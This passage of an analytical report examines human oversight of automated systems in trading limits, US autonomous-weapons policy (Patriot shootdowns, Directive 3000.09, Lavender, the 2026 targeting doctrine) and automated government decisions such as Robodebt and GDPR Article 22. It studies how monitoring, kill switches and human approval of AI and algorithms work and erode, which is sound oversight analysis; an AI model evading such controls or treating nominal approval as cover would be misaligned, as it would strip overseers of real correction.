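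The trader caught the mistake. At 9:07 a separate risk system showed a negative position of $800 million, growing quickly, where the trader expected a positive one of about $1.1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million.

This supports human monitoring, though the conditions were easier than at Knight. The trader knew which order to suspect, and the algorithm was spreading the sale over the whole day. If it had sold as fast as it could, there would have been much less left to cancel.

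The limits had gaps as well. The $2 billion hard block on value applied to each stock separately, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached almost $700 billion without triggering it. A hard block on the whole basket would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk did not get one until 11 days after the incident.

Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in the volatile markets of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. At 5 percent, the control would have suspended more of the orders. Preset limits can therefore erode too, and a loose limit can go unnoticed until it lets through an order it should have stopped. The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total.

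### Who sets the limits, and what gets past them

The main US rule on such limits is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit and capital limits, orders with abnormal prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. The broker sets the thresholds, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

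The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but the staff had mostly listed existing controls without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

EU rules are more specific. The regulation RTS 6 requires trading firms to block orders that exceed set limits on price, value or volume, and to cap the number of messages they send and the number of times a strategy can repeat without a check. In non-binding guidance, ESMA says that the firm's risk and compliance staff should help set these limits and that traders should not be able to override them. It also recommends that traders should have to do something active to dismiss a soft warning, such as entering the order again,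 so that they can't clear hundreds of warnings with one click.

ESMA also expects firms to apply limits to the parent order and to the running total of its child orders. Each of Knight's child orders could look normal by itself, so the loop was visible only in the total.

RTS 6 also requires a kill function. *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, describes this as a means of withdrawing all unexecuted orders immediately. The trading firm decides when to use it, often after an alert from live monitoring. A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, and it would have helped Knight only if someone had been willing to use it before knowing the cause of the problem.

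Exchanges have circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. These halts give people time to think, but they depend on the market as a whole, so a single firm's error may not trigger them. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales were nearly equal in value, so their effects on an index would largely have offset each other. Citigroup's order coincided with a fall of just over 4 percent in a broad European index, too little to trigger a 7 percent halt.

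None of these controls can detect an order that is harmful but ordinary in size and price. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans* describes a hypothetical AI agent that sells £100,000 of its owner's shares in the company where the owner works. The sale makes economic sense and would pass a limit on value or price, but it may be illegal because the owner has inside information.

### The same limits for AI

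Regulators have so far mostly applied these existing rules to AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, reminds them in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) that its rules cover AI like any other technology. It lists AI agents acting "without human validation and approval" as a risk, but leaves each firm to consider where to put a human in the loop and how to restrict what agents do.

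ESMA's position is similar. At some firms, AI now produces the signal to trade and older algorithms turn it into orders, "often directly with no human intervention". ESMA wants firms to account for the risks of such signals when they design their limits. It also suggests retesting after a firm retrains a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a system that nobody has tested. The EU AI Act does not currently list AI trading as a high-risk use, so its requirement of effective human oversight does not apply, though the list is reviewed every year.

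Preset limits still need people who understand them. The British regulator, the FCA, found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms it examined for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), but it relied on documents, data requests and meetings and did not test the controls by sending erroneous orders. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the limits.

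Limits at each firm may also fail to protect the market if AI agents at many firms react the same way to the same news. Breeden (2026) warned that this could amplify volatility in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as deputy governor of the Bank of England. She said that keeping a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank is instead exploring whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Seers (2026) reported the speech as a shift after years of insistence that existing frameworks were sufficient.

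It would be unusual for this industry to adopt such safeguards before AI agents cause a large loss. There may still be time, since Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Professional traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships, though they have an obvious interest in that forecast. Private investors are moving faster. According to Mondaq, the trading platform Robinhood says its customers opened more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents between May and October 2026.

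### Why limits lasted when approval did not

Trading supports the claim that organisations drop human approval when it slows them down, but people have kept some control. They decide in advance how much the software may trade and at what prices, which is human-in-command oversight. Competition has not removed these limits, because a computer checks them almost instantly and the law requires every broker to have them.

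Firms nevertheless tended to install good limits only after losing money, and often only against the mistake they had just made. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. ESMA's guidance on limits likewise came from a review that European regulators began after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets.

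Trading is also unusually well suited to preset limits. Each order has a price and a quantity, so a computer can add up the value of a firm's orders and compare the total with the amount the firm can afford to lose.

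## US weapons: human control from Patriot to the 2026 targeting doctrine

Armed forces face the same pressure for speed that ended human approval in trading, but they rarely have a single number they can limit. An air-defence crew must decide, sometimes within a minute, whether a point on a radar screen is a missile or a friendly aircraft, and either mistake can kill people.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

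The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. In one mode, the crew must order each shot. In another, the system fires by itself unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a friendly aircraft in each mode.

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British board of inquiry later established that the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the two airmen died. The board thought that the software would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because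 the aircraft was about to change course. The crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

This crew was in the loop, but it had little to check the software against, because the symbol, the course and the missing reply all reached it through the system it was supposed to be checking.

On 2 April another battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile, but there was none. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The launchers were on standby, a precaution taken after the loss of the Tornado. An officer ordered the crew to make them ready, apparently without realising that the battery was set to fire automatically. It fired at once, and its missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The soldiers were supervising an automatic system (human-on-the-loop) but seem to have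 believed it would not fire without their approval (human-in-the-loop).

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

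With those proportions, many of the missile warnings from even very good software will be false. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, then over 41,000 flights it would report about four aircraft as missiles, alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would be false. An operator who had watched it perform almost perfectly for weeks would have no sense of how often those warnings were wrong.

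After the shootdowns, the board recommended more operator involvement and control rather than further automation, with new software, displays and training to support it. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, warned that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. His objection resembles Bainbridge's about industrial plants, that a crew that mostly watches will not be ready for the brief moment when it has to disagree with the system.

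### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the US policy on such weapons in November 2012, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) recounts. The policy is called Directive 3000.09, and its latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target:

| Class | Who selects the target | Operator's position | Senior review |
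|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets | In the loop | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | On the loop | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, with no further human input | Neither; people decide only on its use | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

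The directive classifies supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon because they too can select and attack targets once someone switches them on.

An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole category, such as every tank of one model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of how this distinction can become unclear. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that any person selected those targets.

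If a weapon needs senior review, three top officials must approve it before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They must verify that lawyers have reviewed it, that its makers have tested it or plan to test it under realistic conditions, and that operators can understand its controls. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. These limits on time and area are preset, like those in trading. A limit on area is crude because everyone inside it is exposed to the weapon's mistakes, but it still works when the operator has lost contact with the weapon.

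The main exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles. For crewed ships and staffed bases, the attack must be so sudden or so large that a crew could not approve every shot. The exemption applies only to "materiel" targets, objects such as missiles. The Patriot cases show a weakness in that condition, because the software misidentified both aircraft as missiles and a rule confining it to missiles would have saved neither crew. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

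The directive requires every weapon it covers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In its review of the 2023 version, Human Rights Watch objected that neither that version nor the 2012 one explains what level is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control". An official said at a briefing for civil society that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

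The United States has defended the vagueness. In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, its mission to the United Nations said the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. A ship under missile attack and a planned air strike on a building do need different arrangements, but the Pentagon could publish a level for each kind of weapon and situation. Without published levels, it is hard to show that any weapon breaks the rule, and officials could lower the level over the years without changing the directive.

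It is also unclear how much effect the senior reviews have had. In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. The department was still declining to discuss individual reviews after the 2023 update, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The rule may have deterred developers from going beyond semi-autonomous weapons, or they may have found the exemptions broad enough to avoid review.

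Some weapons stay in the semi-autonomous class only because their users choose to keep them there. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack each target. This requirement has survived even though the drone can work without it, which is evidence against the view that capability alone removes human approval. However, a change of procedure, and perhaps of software settings, would be enough to remove it.

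### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The most specific public allegation of humans approving strikes in name only concerns the Israeli military. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that ranked people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about one in ten of the people marked had little or no connection with an armed group.

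If those figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. Checking the target's sex would have caught the women among them but almost none of the men. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 26 eight-hour working days.

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, they told the Guardian that they use no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. They also said that analysts must examine each target independently. If analysts did so consistently, the 20 seconds could have been the last of several checks, which would make it less alarming. The allegation comes from anonymous sources, the military is describing its own conduct, and the records that could settle the dispute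 are secret.

The concern now applies to the United States as well as Israel. Rabechault and Zamora report in *'A moral red line'?* that American forces struck as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher they interviewed, asked what supervision would ensure that an operator was using judgment rather than rubber-stamping the machine's recommendations. The directive does not clearly answer her question, because it covers weapon systems, and software that recommends targets to a person is not obviously one.

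*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes to close this gap by classifying software that selects targets and directs force without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon in its own right. Such software would then be subject to the directive's reviews. The definition would still exclude a Lavender-like system in which a person approves every name, even if that approval is quick and nominal.

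### Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

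Anthropic's objection, as Bloomberg News summarised it in a June story carried by NDTV, was that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The reliability argument weakens as models improve. The case for leaving the final decision to humans could still hold, but only if it rests on something other than the error rate, such as the view that a person must be answerable for a killing.

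Both sides wanted people in command but disagreed about which people. A supplier's ban is a preset limit that the user can't loosen, much like the hard blocks that Citigroup's trader could not override. The government argues that a private company should not hold a veto over elected leaders and their commanders. Similarly, CSIS wants the military to own the software that coordinates drones so that a chief executive can't switch it off.

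The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, later wrote that case into policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, or change it materially without the government's approval. They must also buy advanced models from several suppliers. The second requirement matters more to whether such limits survive, because competition among AI companies lets the government switch from a strict supplier to a laxer one.

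### From starting an action to monitoring it

In April, while the dispute was still recent, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on targeting, the official procedure for deciding what US forces attack. It did not announce the new edition, but Bloomberg reported the contents in June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight, in nearly the same words researchers use.

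The stated reason is speed. The doctrine says the pace of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This passage is in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so it is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it cautions in an appendix that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for what their forces hit.

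A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in reply that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both this reply and the doctrine can be accurate, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns the future. But if officials may decide which decisions count as "critical", they can hand more and more decisions to AI without making the official's statement false.

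Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input, provided that senior officials approve the weapons first. Those officials are in command, but nobody has to be in the loop. This makes a second statement harder to defend. An official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

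### The overdue rewrite

Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It also requires that military AI be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop satisfies this definition, but so would an auditor who corrects the system after an attack, too late to prevent any deaths it caused.

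The deadline has passed, and by early December no new version appeared to be public. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. In October the Hindustan Times still described the existing directive's definition as the US military's wording.

Officials and politicians disagree about how much the rewrite matters. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that hasty changes could lead to American troops being attacked by their own weapons. He added that an adversary might deliberately provoke such incidents, since an ally whose civilians died could close its bases to US forces. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Patriot's history gives some support to both views, since its failures led to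 calls for more human control, but only after three airmen had died.

Congress may settle some of this by law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the senior reviews a legal requirement. According to Liang, the draft also partly defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. A central repository would collect failures and near misses. Another provision would have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding the skills that troops need, a slow loss that procedures don't reveal.

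These requirements mostly describe human-on-the-loop oversight. The draft does not require human approval of each attack, and it urges the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons as much as possible. The House committee's version is less detailed and gives the department more discretion. Enforcement could also be weak, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office meant to confirm that the weapons work as expected by two-thirds.

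The existing safeguards lack staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because human-on-the-loop oversight depends on someone being assigned to watch the system.

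The Pentagon is organising to use such weapons on a much larger scale. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department intends to name its choice of commander by 7 January and to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, and support for it looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

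Hegseth has also pushed to speed up the reviews that take place before a weapon is fielded. In his September memo on defences against drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. He expects lawyers to finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. He also bars repeated safety reviews of an unchanged system in the same use, which seems sensible. These changes don't alter the rules for firing, but deadlines can put human-in-command oversight under time pressure that it otherwise avoids by taking place away from combat.

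### Nuclear launch

Nuclear policy has moved the other way. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already committed, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Congress declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out such a decision. The Senate committee's draft would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

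The guidance that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security forbade agencies from removing the human from these nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum rescinded both the earlier memorandum and its guidance. This does not show that the policy has changed, since the commitment also existed elsewhere and the new memorandum provides for a classified annex.

The obvious explanation for the difference is the size of the potential loss. If an error could start a nuclear war, human review is worthwhile even when errors are extremely rare and the reviewer is mediocre. In September 1983, Soviet warning software indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Unlike the Patriot crew, he had a reason for doubt that did not come from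 the machine.

Whether human approval is kept depends on how the loss from acting wrongly compares with the loss from waiting, not just on how large the possible loss is. A warship that fails to stop a salvo of missiles may lose hundreds of sailors, so the directive lets its weapons fire without approval. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can absorb an attack and still retaliate, so taking ten more minutes to decide would do it much less harm than a mistaken launch.

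Human approval is also easy to keep for nuclear weapons because the decision to use them almost never arises. Approvers face no queue of requests and no fatigue, and a rival gains no daily advantage by doing without the check. The nuclear case therefore does not show that human approval can survive for decisions that come up a thousand times a day.

Even here, human approval could become a formality. A president who decides in a few minutes depends on data from warning systems and on options that planners have prepared. If AI produced both, the president's decision might add little. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June to ban AI for nuclear targeting as well, but the Senate committee left that ban out of its text.

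### Whether speed forces autonomy

The argument that speed makes autonomy necessary combines three different problems. One is the deadline for a single decision. When a missile is seconds away, the defence can't act while a person is still deciding. The argument is correct for this situation, and armed forces accepted it long before modern AI.

Another is volume. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission uses three to six people for each small attack drone, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. CSIS concludes that human operators can't process the data or work at the pace that larger drone forces will require.

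A large number of targets, unlike a tight deadline, still leaves room for human approval, because several people can work at once. If an armed force struck 1,000 targets a day and wanted a full hour of examination for each, it would need 125 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. That would be expensive, and some targets would escape during the review, but a large military could manage it for strikes planned in advance. Software can also take over flying, navigation and coordination, which occupy most of the crew, and leave the choice of target to a person.

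In the early days of the Iran war, US forces struck a girls' school in Minab, beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that outdated data may have labelled the school as a military facility. Buildings don't move, so there was probably time to check the target. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help, such as software that compares each target with public maps and flags any conflict for a person to examine. This would make the human check better informed without adding much time.

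The remaining problem is jamming, which has more to do with Ukraine's and Russia's interest in autonomy than speed does. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. The common remedy keeps a person in the loop by having an operator select the target, while software keeps the drone locked on it for the last seconds after the link fails.

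Russia has gone further. On 6 July 2026, its forces launched about six drones with no radio link towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. According to a New York Times investigation reported by the Hindustan Times, software on one drone selected its target, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people. An analyst at CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

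The need for speed can't explain the use of autonomy in that attack, since a petrol station doesn't move. Autonomy was one way around the jamming, but Russian forces also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and networks of drones that relay one another's signals. Autonomy was cheap, though, with the drone's computer retailing from $249, and a drone without a link doesn't reveal where its operator is.

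Defenders of restraint reply that an army has its own reasons to keep a human check, because an unreliable weapon is a bad weapon. This argument holds when a mistake would hit the army's own troops. It is much weaker when the mistake would harm foreign civilians, as happened in Zaporizhzhia, and the attacker is willing to accept that harm. A bank that pays only part of the cost of its errors has the same weak incentive to prevent them.

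Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, but for three decades most forces still had people select most targets. They did so partly because of law and professional judgment and partly because the machines performed poorly, and as the machines improve, only law and professional judgment remain as restraints.

### What outsiders can check

Other countries can't easily tell whether a force keeps its promises, because a drone that follows an operator's choice may have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that selects its own target. Investigators learned what the Zaporizhzhia drone had done only because its maker had not encrypted the module, so they could read the software in the wreckage.

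This makes a treaty difficult to enforce, though many governments want one. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti*, from the Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt, lists the five that voted against as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, while China was among nine that abstained. The United States has instead offered to work on a non-binding document over five years.

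The nuclear promises are no easier to verify from outside, because no state will open its launch procedures to an adversary. But each side has its own strong reason to keep them, which is perhaps why they were easier to make.

More is possible within a country, where investigators could use the Senate draft's records of target selection to reconstruct a single attack. To find out whether approval is nominal, investigators would also need to know how many proposed targets operators reject, how long operators spend on each, and how many of the false targets planted in exercises they catch. A legislature could demand those figures in closed session without revealing them to an enemy.

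## Automated decisions about citizens: Robodebt and European law

Governments also automate decisions about their own citizens, where speed matters much less than in trading or air defence. An agency does not need to decide within a minute whether a student received too much benefit three years ago. The threat to human review comes mostly from its cost, because an agency told to save money can see the salaries of the officials who read files more easily than the errors they prevent.

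### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran from 2015 to 2019. A royal commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

Before Robodebt, DHS compared the earnings declared by people on benefits with those their employers had reported to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, so DHS treated it only as a reason to investigate. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with large mismatches and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records before DHS decided whether to raise a debt.

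Robodebt was to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Software would send each person the employer's figure and ask for an explanation online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the figure, the software would divide the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and calculate a debt from the result. DHS wanted as few staff involved as possible. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

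The flaw was in the division, because Australian law sets benefits by what a person actually earns in each fortnight. For example, a shop worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from January to June. Under simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She earns nothing while on the benefit, so she owes nothing.

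Her employer, however, reported $13,000 for the whole financial year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $500 each, including the 13 in which she had no job. The software therefore concludes that her benefit should have been $200 lower in each of those 13 fortnights:

(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = $2,600

DHS could add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the false debt to $2,860. To disprove the debt, she would have to find payslips from years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep them for six months.

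Her case would not have been unusual. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebts use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, only about 5 percent of people on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and fewer than 3 percent of people on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year. Averaging gives a reliable fortnightly income only for people with stable incomes. An officer with the pay records would have seen the problem at once.

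### What happened to people and money

In September 2016 DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week. In a press release quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the minister, Alan Tudge, celebrated this as "a jump from 20,000 a year". By late January 2017 the software had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. DHS had reason to expect this, since only about 40 percent of people in its 2015 pilots had made contact. Many letters went to old addresses, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

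In December 2016 and January 2017 the press reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The government kept raising debts from averaged income alone for almost three more years, until November 2019. Shortly afterwards it settled a case in which the Federal Court declared that such figures could not establish a debt. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion.

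Robodebt is a clear case of oversight eroding because people were removed from the process. DHS removed the officers because the predicted savings depended on it. The case does not fit the argument that people drop review because machines have become too good to need it, since the software did little more than subtract and divide. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the software as "extremely rigid".

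In terms of the earlier inequality, the error rate was high, the officers were good at finding errors, and each error did serious harm, so review was clearly worth its cost to the country. But DHS bore little of the harm, and when someone paid a false debt, the payment looked like money saved. Human review can therefore disappear even when the machine is not capable. It may be enough that whoever pays for the review does not suffer from the errors.

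The scheme also saved less than it appeared to. The 20,000 files that officers had reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the money worth recovering. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that badly controlled automation makes poor business sense, though the government recognised this only after four years and a lawsuit.

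People were in command throughout. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In an early briefing, ministers were told that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet left averaging out and stated that no legislation was required. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and officials never asked for the final version. Ministers could have withdrawn the system at any time in those four years, but human-in-command oversight doesn't give people a reason to use their power to stop a system.

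### Article 22 and the token human

European law, by contrast, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right is set out in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. A demand to repay benefits or a refusal of credit would normally qualify as such a decision.

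There are three exceptions. A computer may decide alone if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

If the GDPR had applied in Australia, DHS would presumably have needed the third exception, and therefore a law. The royal commission thought legislation to permit averaging would certainly have met opposition in parliament and among the public, which may be why officials avoided asking for it.

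Article 22's weakness is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can escape it by having a person approve them. If DHS had hired 20 officers to approve its 20,000 letters a week, each working 40 hours, they would have had under two and a half minutes per letter and seen only the averaged figure. They would have approved the shop worker's debt, and the decision would no longer have looked automated.

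In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suspect that the vast majority of AI systems will fall outside these GDPR protections because a person plays some part in them. They worry that the public may learn very little about what that person does. This creates a perverse incentive, because adding a human who doesn't affect the decision can leave a citizen with fewer rights than full automation would.

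Europe's data protection authorities stated in guidelines adopted in 2018 that human involvement counts only if it is more than token and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have sometimes applied that standard. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's dismissals of drivers for alleged fraud were automated decisions because the staff involved had played little more than a symbolic part.

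But those drivers had to go to court to establish it. A refused applicant receives a signed letter and cannot tell whether the signatory spent an hour or four seconds on the file.

The EU's newer Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, avoids the word. It provides for human review of decisions that automated systems take or merely support, as Ponce Del Castillo (2026) explains in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*. It also requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. An employer cannot avoid the review rule by adding a token human, but it could still have someone approve an account closure in name only.

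### The SCHUFA ruling: when a score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to calculate how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described the method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

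That argument would have left her unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bank that made the decision did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did, had supposedly decided nothing. The court called this a gap in legal protection. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

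The ruling also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it. The court left the German judges to decide whether national law validly authorised scoring as an exception.

This test matters for human-in-the-loop oversight because it depends on how much the score influences the decision. Even if a loan officer makes the final decision on an application, the law can treat the decision as the computer's if she nearly always does what the score suggests. An investigator doesn't have to watch her work or know what she was thinking.

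The test is imprecise, though, because the court did not define "strongly". Even an officer who studies every file would agree with a very accurate score nearly every time, so as scores improve, a growing share of careful human review may legally count as automated decision-making. This is probably good for applicants, who would gain the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision, but it gives banks one less reason to employ a reviewer.

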